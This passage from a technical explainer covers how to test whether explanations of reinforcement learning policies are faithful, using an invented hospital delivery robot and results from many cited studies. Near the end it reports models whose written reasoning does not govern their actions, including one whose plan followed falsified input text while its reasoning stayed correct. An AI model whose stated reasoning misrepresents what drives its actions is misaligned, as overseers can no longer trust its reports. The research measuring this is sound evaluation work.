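| Agreement under the surrogate's control | Share of matching actions in the states that the surrogate reaches when it drives |
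| Return ratio | The surrogate's average return divided by the policy's |
| Critical-state agreement | Share of matching actions in states where the choice of action makes a large difference |
| Action error | For continuous actions, the mean squared difference, or the share of states in which the difference stays within a tolerance |

Action agreement is the most common measure, and "fidelity" refers to it in most papers that don't define the term. It should be measured on states that the surrogate did not see in training. For example, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports agreement on 20,000 held-out pairs of states and actions. Its trees have about 1,800 splits at a depth of 15, enough to memorise much of the training data.

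Even on fresh states, action agreement can reward a surrogate for ignoring everything interesting. Suppose the engineer logs 1,000 states of the invented delivery robot and compares two surrogates with the policy:

| The policy's action | States | Surrogate A correct | Surrogate B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 900 | 900 | 790 |
| Slow | 70 | 0 | 62 |
| Stop | 30 | 0 | 28 |
| Action agreement | | 90.0% | 88.0% |
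| Balanced agreement | | 33.3% | 89.9% |

Surrogate A always predicts "continue". It has the higher action agreement because the robot spends most of its day rolling along an empty corridor. Balanced agreement weights the three actions equally. For B, it is the average of 87.8 per cent (790/900), 88.6 per cent (62/70) and 93.3 per cent (28/30).

B is the better explanation because the engineer asked when the robot slows, and A predicts that it never does. A is wrong in all 100 states in which the robot slowed or stopped, while B is right in 90 of them. The engineer can also read and question the conditions on every branch of B that ends in "slow" or "stop".

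B's main weakness, which neither score shows, is that it often predicts that the robot will slow or stop when the robot in fact continues. This happens in 110 states, while B correctly predicts slowing or stopping in only 90, so more than half of these predictions are wrong. The engineer can look up the 110 states to check whether patients were nearby. The errors do little harm if the corridor was empty, but if patients were nearby, they are dangerous under the ward operator's specification, and B should not go on the operator's screen, however useful it is to the engineer. A fidelity report should therefore also give, for each action that the surrogate predicts, how often the prediction is right.

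Dominant actions are common in practice. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) fitted a tree with 100 leaves to a policy that switches connections in an electricity grid. The tree agreed with the policy's most probable action in 78.3 per cent of test states, but 89.6 per cent of the samples fell in a single leaf, which always gives the same switching action. To interpret the 78.3 per cent, we would need the score of a rule that always gives that action. Agreement rose to 99.9 per cent when three candidate actions counted instead of one, but this is probably easy to achieve when a policy relies on so few actions.

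In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained agents on two Atari games and a simulated moon lander, then fitted a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to each agent as surrogates. In the extreme case, agents trained with the A2C algorithm took the same action throughout each Atari game, including all 173,506 recorded states of Ms. Pac-Man. Every surrogate matched these agents perfectly, and Qian and colleagues rightly treat those results as uninformative.

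### Letting the surrogate drive

Agreement on logged states is enough if the engineer asks about one state at a time. If she uses the tree to work through a sequence of events, such as what the robot does after it fails to slow, she also needs to know whether the tree stays close to the policy as the tree's errors add up. She can test this by measuring agreement under the surrogate's control, which means letting the tree control the robot in simulation and comparing its actions with the policy's in the states the robot reaches. A low score may exaggerate the problem, because a poor tree can lead the robot into states that never came up in the policy's training, where the policy's own actions are close to arbitrary. The robot won't reach those states while the policy is in control.

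The return ratio also requires the surrogate to control the agent, but it compares only total rewards. It can be much higher or lower than the surrogate's agreement with the policy, as Bastani and colleagues show with a small constructed case. An agent starts in the middle of a row of states. The best policy goes left almost to the end and then down, to a large reward. A slightly smaller reward lies at the far right. A surrogate that always goes left matches the best policy everywhere except at the turn, but earns nothing. One that always goes right is wrong at practically every step and still earns almost the full amount.

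Bastani and colleagues conclude that plain agreement ranks the two surrogates the wrong way round. That is right if the surrogate will replace the policy. But as a description of the agent's behaviour, "always go left" is correct until the turning, while "always go right" would send the reader to the wrong end of the row. Neither is good enough, because both leave out the turning, which earns the reward, but the first would be more useful to someone who wanted to know where to stand.

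Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, object that methods such as VIPER optimise for reward and neglect consistency with the original policy. They added a penalty to the training objective that grows with the squared difference between the policy's action probabilities and the surrogate's. On a StarCraft II task with three marines, their trees matched 89.3 per cent of the policy's actions, against 66.0 per cent for VIPER and 71.7 per cent for DAgger.

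With eight marines the advantage in agreement shrank, to 79.1 per cent against VIPER's 76.5. VIPER's tree won 0.7 per cent of its games. A support vector machine, a different kind of classifier, which Liu and colleagues trained with their own method, matched 76.9 per cent of actions, practically the same as VIPER's tree, but won 78.8 per cent of its games, more than 100 times as often. The two models' mismatches must have occurred in very different situations or had very different consequences.

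Qian and colleagues report a similar reversal for the moon lander that they trained with DQN, another reinforcement learning algorithm:

| Surrogate | Action agreement | Return, as a share of the policy's |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

They conclude that return should be the primary measure and agreement a secondary diagnostic, but the reverse seems better for explaining the policy. A surrogate that earns twice as much as the policy is landing differently from it, and an engineer who read the surrogate would overestimate her robot. The best return ratio for an explanation is 100 per cent, so 198 and 46 per cent are both warning signs. The ratio is also unstable when the policy earns little, so it is safer to report both returns in their original units.

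The tree's poor return may be partly due to how it was trained. Qian and colleagues fitted their surrogates only to states that the original policy visited, a practice that Ross and colleagues warn about. This worked well in the two games, where the trees for agents that used more than one action kept about 99 to 103 per cent of the return, but less well for the lander, where a few bad thrusts can cause a crash. Linear regression failed on the lander, with a return of −1,471 per cent of the DQN policy's, partly because it treats action numbers as quantities, as if firing the main engine (action 2) were twice firing the left one (action 1).

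A return ratio of 100 per cent does not prove that the simplified model and the policy behave alike either. In a simplified version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree from a network, and both earned the maximum score of 250. Fifty test games revealed no difference between them, but a verification tool then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree makes the paddle oscillate, so that it may miss the ball. The network did not fail from that position, so an engineer reading the tree would have looked for a fault that the network doesn't have.

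### Critical states

The engineer can check whether mismatches fall where they matter by measuring agreement only in critical states. One way to select these states is to set a threshold on VIPER's weight, but in the hospital example, a threshold low enough to include the state with the nurse and a one-in-five chance of a close pass would also include the empty corridor.

Estimating risk separately from reward avoids the problem. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) trains one estimator for the agent's expected reward and another for its future safety violations. It counts a state as safety-critical if an action that the policy chooses there has an estimated risk above a threshold. For the delivery robot, it would be better to use the riskiest of the three available actions, because a policy that correctly slows for the nurse chooses an action without that risk, and the state would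 not be counted. Continuing towards her scores 0.18 (the 0.2 chance, discounted by 0.9), and every action in the empty corridor scores zero.

Critical states are usually rare, which makes the score uncertain. Surrogate B's 28 correct stops out of 30 are compatible with a true rate from about 79 to 98 per cent, even if the 30 states are independent, which they probably aren't. A robot that waits for a slow patient logs the same stop many times, so 30 states may come from only four or five encounters. The engineer should count encounters rather than states, and stage more of them in simulation if the log contains too few.

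The surrogate in *xSRL* is a graph. Its nodes are groups of similar states, and its edges are the agent's actions, labelled with their probabilities. In a simulated navigation task, the graph predicted 63.4 per cent of the agent's actions in ordinary runs, but only 42.8 per cent when an attacker interfered with the agent's actions at a rate of 50 per cent. For three agents with added safety mechanisms, it predicted between 31.7 and 34.3 per cent. A surrogate's fidelity in normal operation is therefore weak evidence of its fidelity when something goes wrong or after someone changes the policy. The delivery robot's engineer would need to measure fidelity again with a faulty distance sensor, for example, and after each repair.

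Shefin and colleagues also checked the risk figures on the graph against the agent's own estimates. They describe the error as below 33.5 per cent, even under attack, but in their results for this task only one of the five agents has an error that low, at 33.2 per cent. The other four have errors of 43.1 to 62.8 per cent. An operator should not treat the graph's risk figures as measured probabilities of an accident.

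### Continuous actions

If the delivery robot's policy set an exact speed instead of choosing among three actions, surrogate and policy would almost never match to the last decimal place. The usual measure is then the mean squared error:

error = average of (policy's action − surrogate's action)²

Suppose one surrogate is wrong by 0.05 metres per second in every state. Another is exact in 99 states out of 100 and wrong by 0.5 metres per second in the remaining one, where the robot passes a nurse. Both have a mean squared error of 0.0025. With a tolerance of 0.1 metres per second, the first agrees with the policy in 100 per cent of states and the second in 99 per cent. This ranks them correctly but makes the difference look trivial. The engineer should therefore also report the largest error and the error in critical states, and base the tolerance on what matters in the corridor, such as the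 change in speed that would turn a safe pass into a close one.

Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, tested surrogates for continuous actions on nine simulated control tasks, including a hopping robot, a running "half-cheetah" and a robot arm that reaches for a target. Their trees split on weighted combinations of features, and each leaf contains a small formula instead of a fixed action. They trained three policies per task and three surrogates per policy, then measured return over 1,000 runs of each surrogate. Their method usually had the lowest error, followed by Cubist, an older rule-learning method. Ordinary decision trees usually matched the policy less closely and sometimes earned less than 75 per cent of its return.

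A lower error did not always mean a higher return, because small deviations accumulate and lead the robot into different states. Balancing two linked poles was especially sensitive to these deviations. On the half-cheetah, Cubist had a slightly higher return than the new method, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Errors can also form a pattern that is hidden by averaging over separate states. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a decision tree imitates a network that balances a pole on a cart. On recorded states, the tree's forces closely match the network's. But when the tree controls the cart, it switches rapidly between a few fixed forces, whereas the network pushes smoothly. The engineer can find such chattering by comparing the changes in action from one step to the next, which takes little extra work once she has the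 runs. On the delivery robot, chattering would appear as a jerky approach to patients, and she might wrongly blame the policy.

### What people read and what the score covers

A fidelity score applies only to the version of the surrogate that was tested. *ReShap* prints its trees to a depth of three so that people can read them, but reports agreement and return for the full trees. The printed trees are probably less faithful, because pruning merges cases that the full trees separate, though a reader may assume that both are equally faithful. The evaluator therefore has to score the same pruned tree that the engineer sees.

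People's performance with a surrogate can't replace a score for how closely it matches the policy. Qian and colleagues showed 50 participants situations from Ms. Pac-Man with a decision tree, and asked them to work out the action in four cases. The researchers recorded answers, response times and a trust rating from 1 to 5. They marked an answer correct if it matched the tree's output, regardless of what the original policy would have done, so a participant could get full marks with a tree that described the policy badly. The study therefore measures whether people can follow the tree. The trust ratings are hard to interpret because the study has no second explanation for comparison. It is also unclear whether participants used the published tree, because it begins by testing feature 13, while the four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12.

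Shefin and colleagues' study was larger, with 270 participants in nine groups of 30. Some groups saw estimates of reward and risk for single moments, some saw only the graph, and some saw the graph with the estimates added. Participants said what the agent would probably do in a high-risk state, why it chose that action, and whether it would reach its goal safely.

| Explanation | Correct answers, attacked agents without protection | Correct answers, agents with a safety mechanism |
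|---|---|---|
| Estimates only | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph only | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Graph with estimates | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combination works best, as they had hypothesized. However, the estimates added nothing to the graph for the unprotected agents, which are the ones an operator most needs to understand. Every group also had some explanation, so the study can't show how much any explanation improved on simply watching the agent.

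Participants also answered more questions correctly about the protected agents, even though the graphs for those agents had lower fidelity scores, matching about 32 to 34 per cent of actions compared with 42.8 per cent for the attacked agent. One likely reason is that it is easier to guess whether an agent will succeed when it usually does. An evaluator who had only the participants' answers would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which graphs were more faithful.

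### The same actions for different reasons

The main objection to all these measures is that a surrogate can match every one of the policy's actions and still misrepresent why the policy takes them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this in setting out their method's assumptions. They count two systems as equivalent only if both their processes and their results agree, and matching results don't establish that the processes agree. This is a serious gap because the engineer asked for the reason as well as the action.

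In the invented hospital, staff park beds along one stretch of the corridor, and people squeeze past them. In each of 100 logged stops, a person was ahead of the robot and the gap was narrow. One tree predicts a stop when a person is ahead, and another predicts a stop when the gap is narrow. Both agree with the policy in all 100 states, so no further analysis of the log will distinguish between them.

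The engineer can tell the two trees apart by altering the states. The policy gives an action for any eight readings she enters, including combinations that never occurred. She takes the 100 states, moves the person 20 metres away, leaves the gap as it is, and runs the policy again. Suppose it still stops in 94 of them. The tree that splits on the gap predicts "stop", so it matches the policy in 94 cases, while the tree that splits on the person predicts "continue" and matches in six. She then runs the reverse test, putting the person back and widening the gap. Tests of feature scores use much the same idea.

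Lopez-Miguel and colleagues include altered states in the surrogate's training data. They group the states that the policy visits, add a little random noise to the centre of each group, and have the policy label the results. The surrogate then learns how the policy acts near familiar states, and an evaluator can generate test states in the same way. But small noise would not move a person 20 metres, so the two hospital trees would probably still be tied. The engineer has to think of the rival reason before she can design an alteration that tests it.

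Altered states must be plausible. A sensor reading in which a person walks through a ten-centimetre gap shows only how the network responds to an impossible input. Testing every altered state is also impossible. For a decision tree, software can calculate exactly how far a state must change before the action changes. Bastani and colleagues did this for their Pong tree in under three seconds per state. When they used a verification tool to find the same distance for a neural network, four states took between 12 and 649 seconds, and a fifth state was unfinished after an hour.

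How strong the objection is depends on what the engineer means by "why". If she wants to know which changes in the corridor would have changed the action, a surrogate that agreed with the policy in every possible state would give her the complete answer, and each well-chosen test brings her closer to it. If she wants to know how the network computes its action, because she plans to retrain it or reuse part of it, even perfect agreement would not be enough, since two different calculations can give the same result for every input.

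She could avoid the question by letting the tree drive the robot, as Roth and colleagues did with their navigation trees. The tree's splits would then be the real reasons for the robot's actions, and agreement with the retired network would no longer matter. But she would have to show that the tree is safe in the corridor, including in states where its actions differ from those of the network the hospital had already tested.

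## Checking the accuracy of feature scores and verbal explanations

A decision tree gives an action in every state, so the engineer can count how often it matches the policy. Feature scores and sentences such as "Stopped for person ahead" don't give an action, so she has to work out what else would be true if the explanation were accurate, and check that. For example, if the robot stopped because a nurse was close, it should be less likely to stop when the distance to the nurse is removed from the policy's input.

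### Masking the features an explanation names

In the invented hospital, the delivery robot meets a nurse, and its policy assigns a probability of 0.92 to stopping. According to the explanation, the two most important features are the distance to the nearest person and that person's heading. The engineer masks both by replacing their values with ones that carry no information about this nurse, and runs the policy again. She then restores the original values and masks two of the other six features, chosen at random.

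| Input to the policy | Probability of stopping | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| All eight features | 0.92 | |
| The two named features masked | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Two random features masked | 0.85 | 0.07 |

Masking the named features lowers the probability nearly nine times as much as masking the random ones, which is good evidence for the explanation. The comparison is needed because changing any part of the input might slightly change the policy's output. One random pair might not be representative, but eight features make only 28 pairs, so she can test them all. If masking the corridor's free width and the robot's speed lowered the probability to 0.10, the explanation would have left out the most important pair.

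The test also works in reverse. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removing what an explanation calls important should hurt the agent's performance, and removing everything else should make little difference. Suppose the engineer keeps the distance and heading, masks the other six features, and sees the probability fall to 0.45. The two named features matter, but so does at least one of the six that the explanation leaves out.

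Masking one feature at a time can miss important features. Suppose the policy stops the robot whenever a person is close or the gap is narrow, and both are true. If the engineer masks either feature, the other still triggers the stop, so neither seems to matter.

### Shapley values for policies

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, deal with this problem by revealing the features in every possible order and averaging what each one adds. The value of feature *i* is

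φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where *n* is the number of features, the sum runs over every set C of features that excludes *i*, and v(C) is the probability of stopping when the policy has only the features in C.

The calculation is short if the engineer leaves six features visible throughout and scores only the distance and the heading. The probability is 0.30 with both masked and 0.92 with both visible. Suppose it is 0.80 with only the distance visible and 0.50 with only the heading visible. The distance adds 0.50 if she reveals it first and 0.42 if she reveals it second, so its value is the average, 0.46. The heading adds 0.20 or 0.12, so its value is 0.16. The two values sum to 0.62, which is the full drop in the table.

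The meaning of the scores depends on what v measures. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) distinguishes between an agent's behaviour, its outcomes and its predictions. The distance to the ward door strongly affects the delivery robot's expected return, but it may hardly affect whether the robot stops for a nurse. A nurse who asks why the robot stopped needs scores for behaviour, because scores for expected return would rank the distance to the door near the top.

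Exact values take a lot of computation when there are many features. Eight features have 256 subsets, which a computer can check in a moment, but 30 have over a billion. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) introduced FastSVERL, a method that estimates the values instead. They designed it to handle difficulties that classifiers don't have, such as decisions that depend on one another over many steps and agents that are still learning. Estimating adds error, so anyone who uses an estimate should compare it with exact values on a smaller problem. The delivery robot's engineer can calculate the exact values.

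### Masked states that the policy never met

Even exact Shapley values depend on the value that replaces a masked feature. If the engineer sets the distance to zero, the input places the nurse in contact with the robot, and the policy may become more likely to stop. If she sets both features to their averages, she may produce a combination that never occurred in training. The fall from 0.92 to 0.30 might then reflect an unfamiliar input rather than the importance of the nurse.

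The choice of mask can reverse a result. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five ways of making saliency maps for agents trained on four Atari games, using 1,000 states per game. They began with a fully masked screen and uncovered about 1.2 per cent of it at a time, starting with the pixels that the map ranked highest. An accurate map should restore the agent's output quickly and so earn a high score. They ran the test once with a black mask and once with a mask of random pixel values. These are some of the scores for Pac-Man, when they measured the Q-value of the agent's chosen action:

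| How the map was made | Score with black mask | Score with random mask |
|---|---|---|
| Covering patches of the screen in black | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Covering patches in grey | Close to a random map | 2.98 |
| At random, as a baseline | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The black-patch map scored nearly six times as high as a random map under one mask but lower than a random map under the other. Scores also varied widely from state to state. No method did well in every version of the test, and the best method depended on whether Huber and colleagues measured the value of the situation or the advantage of the chosen action over the other actions.

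The delivery robot's engineer can avoid the worst masks by taking replacement values from the robot's log. She copies the distance and heading from another logged state and runs the policy. She repeats this with a few hundred states and averages the results. Each copied value is realistic, but it may not fit with the other six features. To fix this, she can copy only from states that resemble the present one in those six features.

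This second remedy can credit the wrong feature. Suppose the policy is stopping for the narrow gap beside the parked beds, where people squeeze past. If she masks the gap and fills it in from similar states, the replacement will nearly always be another narrow gap, so the policy will still stop and the gap will look unimportant. Copying from unrelated states would reveal the gap's effect, but it would also create some odd combinations of features. She should run both versions and report both. If they disagree, the features probably tend to occur together, and she needs a simulator to separate their effects.

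### Randomising the network

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on what the agent learned, such as when it only outlines the objects on the screen. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check for this in image classifiers in 2018. The tester replaces the network's learned numbers with random ones, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and produces a new explanation at each stage. If the delivery robot's feature scores stay the same after the engineer randomises the output layer, they can't be describing how the network chooses its actions.

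Huber and colleagues applied this check to their five methods, and most passed. The exception was the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps changed little when the output layer became random. Their original formula adds up the changes in the outputs for all actions. When Huber and colleagues counted only the action the agent had chosen, the maps depended far more on what the network had learned. LIME, which scores whole segments of the image, also did poorly on one of three similarity measures, but probably because the segments' edges stay in the same place whatever the network does.

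An explanation that passes the check may still describe the network wrongly, because passing shows only that the explanation depends on the network. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) describes a more demanding alternative, the White Box Check, which applies the explanation method to a transparent model whose decision process is already known. The engineer could write a small policy that stops only when the gap is under one metre, then see whether the method gives the gap the highest score. A method that fails on this simple rule is unlikely to do better on a neural network, though one that succeeds could still fail there.

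### Changing the world instead of the input

People who are shown which pixels matter to an agent usually go on to say what the agent has learned and what it is trying to do. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers about reinforcement learning. Forty of them proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

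Atrey and colleagues tested three claims of this kind by changing the game's state, so that the agent still saw a screen the game could produce. In Breakout, players bounce a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Saliency maps highlight the hole that an agent makes in the wall, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at it. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting did not move with the hole. It weakened when the hole moved left and strengthened when the hole moved right.

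In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned less, by an amount that depended on the change, usually because it died earlier, but the highlighting stayed almost the same. The score influenced the agent, as the maps suggested, but the maps did not show how. The third claim was that the agent watches for nearby enemies, but moving enemies closer barely changed how strongly the maps highlighted them.

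They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. The Breakout map may still have been accurate. The agent may have learned to use holes only on the side where it usually makes them, in which case the human mistake was to generalise to all holes. Because the study used only one trained agent per game, it can't show how often such claims fail.

Their remedy is to write each claim in three parts before testing it: what is salient, what the agent has therefore learned, and what it does as a result. For the delivery robot, the claim might be that the nurse's distance has a high score, so the policy has learned to detect people in the robot's path, and the robot stops for them. The engineer can test this by moving the nurse in the simulator and letting the simulated sensors produce all eight readings. She has to watch for side effects, because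 moving the nurse may also widen the free gap. Replacing the nurse with a linen bin of the same width would remove the person and keep the gap.

### Masking time steps

Some explanations pick out moments instead of features. For example, an explanation might attribute the outcome of a delivery to two steps. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, researchers test such explanations by removing the states an explanation marks as critical and measuring how much the agent's performance drops. One way to remove a state's influence is to replace the policy's action there with a random one.

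Suppose the delivery robot earns an average total reward of 10, without discounting. If it acts randomly at the two steps labelled critical in the explanation, the average falls to 1, because the robot passes too close to someone in three runs out of ten, with a penalty of 30 each time. If it acts randomly at two other steps instead, the average falls only to 9, because the robot takes about one extra step. The steps labelled critical are therefore the ones where the choice of action matters.

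This result doesn't explain why the policy chose as it did at those steps. Like VIPER's weights, it depends on the reward, so the test would not count blocking a doorway for a minute as critical, however much that matters on the ward. A random action can also take the robot somewhere it has never been, the same problem that masking has. Using the policy's second choice instead of a random action reduces that risk.

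*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging explanation methods by whether they help someone repair a faulty agent. In its benchmark, EvalXRL, a coding language model uses an explanation to diagnose a malfunction and then repairs the agent. The repaired agent's reward becomes the explanation method's score. The benchmark is still a plan, without results. It would measure usefulness for engineers, which is related to accuracy but distinct from it, since a good programmer may find a fault despite a misleading explanation. To separate the two, the benchmark would need a comparison with repairs made without any explanation.

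### Checking text one claim at a time

A verbal explanation usually makes several claims, and they can differ in accuracy. Suppose the screen in the hospital reads, "Stopped because a patient was two metres ahead. Would have continued if she had been walking away. Stopping avoided a close pass." The engineer splits this into five claims and chooses a check for each:

| Claim | Check | Invented result |
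|---|---|---|
| The robot stopped | Read the action log | True |
| A patient was two metres ahead | Read the sensor log and compare it with the ward's camera | True |
| The robot stopped because of her | Move her away, keep the gap and run the policy | False: it still stops |
| It would have continued if she had been walking away | Reverse her heading and run the policy | False: it still stops |
| Stopping avoided a close pass | Make the robot continue in 100 simulated runs | Overstated: 20 runs include a close pass |

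Two of the five claims are true, a score of 40 per cent. Adding true claims about the battery charge, the destination, the time, the speed and the corridor's width would raise the score to 70 per cent, but the stated reason for stopping would still be false. The engineer should therefore report claims about facts separately from claims about causes. She should also check whether the text omits any of the features that mattered most in the masking test, as it does here with the gap.

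*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scored claims by type for DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm and writes out its reasoning before each batch of movements. An AI judge compared 996 passages for each type of claim with what the robot's cameras showed. Claims about which objects were present were correct in 94.4 per cent of cases, claims about where things were in 82.2 per cent, claims about whether the robot was holding something in 69.3 per cent, and claims about what it should do next in 68.8 per cent. The text was least reliable about the robot's own situation and actions, which an overall average would have hidden.

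The AI judge can also be wrong. In another part of the study, on a driving model, a second AI judge marked fewer passages correct than the first on a sample of 100 scenes, though its verdicts also showed an improvement from the researchers' method. Evaluators should have people check a sample of an AI judge's verdicts before relying on the rest.

### Where the text comes from

Some explanations are easier to check because of how they are made. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes a system that answers fixed-form questions about a robot's behaviour, such as "When do you stop?" The system finds the states in which the robot stops, then searches for a short combination of ready-made conditions that covers those states and excludes the others. The answer might be "I stop when a person is within two metres."

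This sentence refers to a definite set of states, so the engineer can check it by counting. Suppose the log contains 1,000 states, the robot stops in 30 of them, and a person is within two metres in 40. If 27 states are in both groups, the sentence covers 90 per cent of the stops, but the robot stops in only 67.5 per cent of the states where a person is that close. The main weakness is that the system's vocabulary is limited to conditions someone has defined. If nobody has defined a condition for narrow gaps, the system can only describe the stops in terms of people, even if narrow gaps are the cause.

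A language model can answer any question in any words, but nothing ensures that its answers match the robot's policy. It can write "Stopped for person ahead" without any information about this robot, because robots are generally expected to stop for people. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports far fewer invented claims when the language model received a decision path, the series of tests that leads to an action in a decision tree. Describing the agent's behaviour through states instead sometimes led to more invented claims than giving no description, apparently because the model answered more cautiously without one.

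The same study found no significant correlation between how often the language model made things up and how well it predicted the agent's actions. The engineer therefore can't take a correct prediction as evidence that the reasons are right. The decision path can also be wrong, because it is accurate only to the extent that the tree matches the policy.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) addresses the problem of plausible guesses with CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, a benchmark set in an open-ended game where general knowledge isn't enough to answer questions about a particular agent. For models that classify tables of data, it also tests whether an explanation predicts which way an edit will move the model's output, so guessing scores 0.5. The engineer could apply the first idea by training a version of the delivery robot with an odd habit, such as stopping for narrow gaps but not for people, and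 checking whether the verbal explanation mentions it. She could apply the second by asking someone who has read only the explanation whether widening the gap would make a stop more or less likely.

### Whether a robot's reasoning text governs its actions

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and instructions into robot actions, and many of them write a passage of reasoning before they act. This text may not be the reason for the action, even though the same model produces both, because the model might derive the action directly from the image and generate the text separately. To test whether the text affects the action, researchers replace the text, leave the image unchanged, and check whether the action changes in the way the new text implies.

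*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested three driving models in a simulator, first comparing each model's stated intention, such as slowing down, with its planned speed. ORION's text matched its plans in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the situation and the distance. Alpamayo 1.5's text matched much less often in some situations, with a rate of 13 per cent when approaching a stopped car in its lane. This was partly because the text often still called for slowing after the car it was driving had nearly stopped.

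Replacing the text reversed the ranking. One passage that accompanied braking shortened ORION's planned path in 81.9 per cent of steps, and the same words in random order did so in 81.4 per cent. The single word "depicts", repeated, did so in 90.4 per cent, with nearly twice the effect. ORION's text influences its driving, but not through the text's meaning. Alpamayo 1.5 planned to slow down when the text mentioned a pedestrian or a car, and to speed up when the text contained an instruction to accelerate. When Nguyen and colleagues put a pedestrian near the kerb and replaced the text with a false statement that the road was clear, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in all four trials. When a stopped car filled the lane, the false text had no effect. Alpamayo learned from real roads, so it may have relied more on text because the simulated images were unfamiliar.

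Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models on recordings of real roads. They subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase, so that sensitivity to wording would not count as sensitivity to meaning, and compared the remainder with the effect of blanking the cameras. For ORION and AutoVLA, changing the meaning had on average 3.3 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler had 15.7 per cent. For Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the decision had 19.5 per cent of that effect and moved the end of the planned path about 2.1 metres further than a paraphrase did. The percentage makes this change sound small because blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison.

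They also checked, without altering anything, whether each model went to the side it had announced. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another. Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 71 of 155, no better than chance. AutoVLA's text therefore describes its direction well despite having little influence on its path. Alpamayo's text does influence its path but is a poor guide to direction. The comparison may favour AutoVLA. Its left and right paths ended about seven metres apart on the first dataset, which suggests real turns, and both the text and the path could have followed the navigation instruction. Alpamayo often announced slight nudges within a lane, which a bend in the road could easily hide.

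A model can also base its plan on something other than the camera or its own reasoning. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that driving agents learned to rely on text supplied with the input. When the researchers falsified that text, GPT-4o still described the scene correctly, but its planned path followed the false information. Someone who read only the reasoning would have found no error in it.

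### Conflicting results for one robot arm

Two studies of DeepThinkVLA reached nearly opposite conclusions. Karnik and colleagues corrected the model's reasoning as it wrote. The share of correct claims about what the robot was holding rose from 69.3 to 90.2 per cent, but the model completed 78.3 per cent of 1,509 tasks, compared with 78.9 per cent without the corrections. In a separate test on 100 runs, the model succeeded in 86 per cent with its own reasoning text, 89 per cent with correct text, 90 per cent with gibberish and 91 per cent with no text. These differences are within the margin of error.

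Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, changed the instruction as well as the reasoning. They swapped the names of objects, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box", and ran each combination 600 times:

| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with objects swapped | 76.5% |
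| Objects swapped | The model's own, from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | Text from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

With the wrong instruction, correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points and helped in all ten tasks. Trinh and colleagues did not test the wrong instruction with an empty text, so part of the gain may come from removing bad reasoning rather than supplying good reasoning.

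The studies' results probably differ mostly because of what information the model had besides the reasoning. Trinh and colleagues chose ten tasks that all take place in the same scene, so the robot could learn what to do only from language. When they corrupted the instruction, the right goal appeared only in the reasoning. In Karnik and colleagues' tests, the instruction was correct and the reasoning mostly repeated what the model already had. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because even with a correct instruction, swapped reasoning did harm in Trinh and colleagues' study, while similar edits did no measurable harm in Karnik and colleagues' study. The tests with a correct instruction are more relevant to judging the reasoning as an explanation of normal operation, and they give little reason to trust it.

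Karnik and colleagues also compared the text with the gripper's movements. When the text included an intention to grasp or release, the gripper moved accordingly in 9.0 per cent of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9 per cent and barely moved in the rest. Some of the cases with little movement may be harmless, since the text can mention a grasp while the robot is still approaching the object, but the opposite movements are less likely to be harmless.

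Removing the reasoning altogether is a test of limited value because it may change the model's computation in several ways at once, much as masking a feature can, as *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) points out. That paper's experiments altered the text instead and found that it strongly influenced decisions when it came before the action. *Fast ECoT* (2025) uses a more gradual test. It forces the model to act after one step of reasoning, then two, and so on, and measures how far each action is from the final one. If the early actions are already close to the final one, the later reasoning contributed little.

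### Consistent text and its limits

Editing text and rerunning a model takes time, so it would be convenient to judge the text by reading it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, break a driving model's reasoning into a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, and check five links:

- from the camera image to the description
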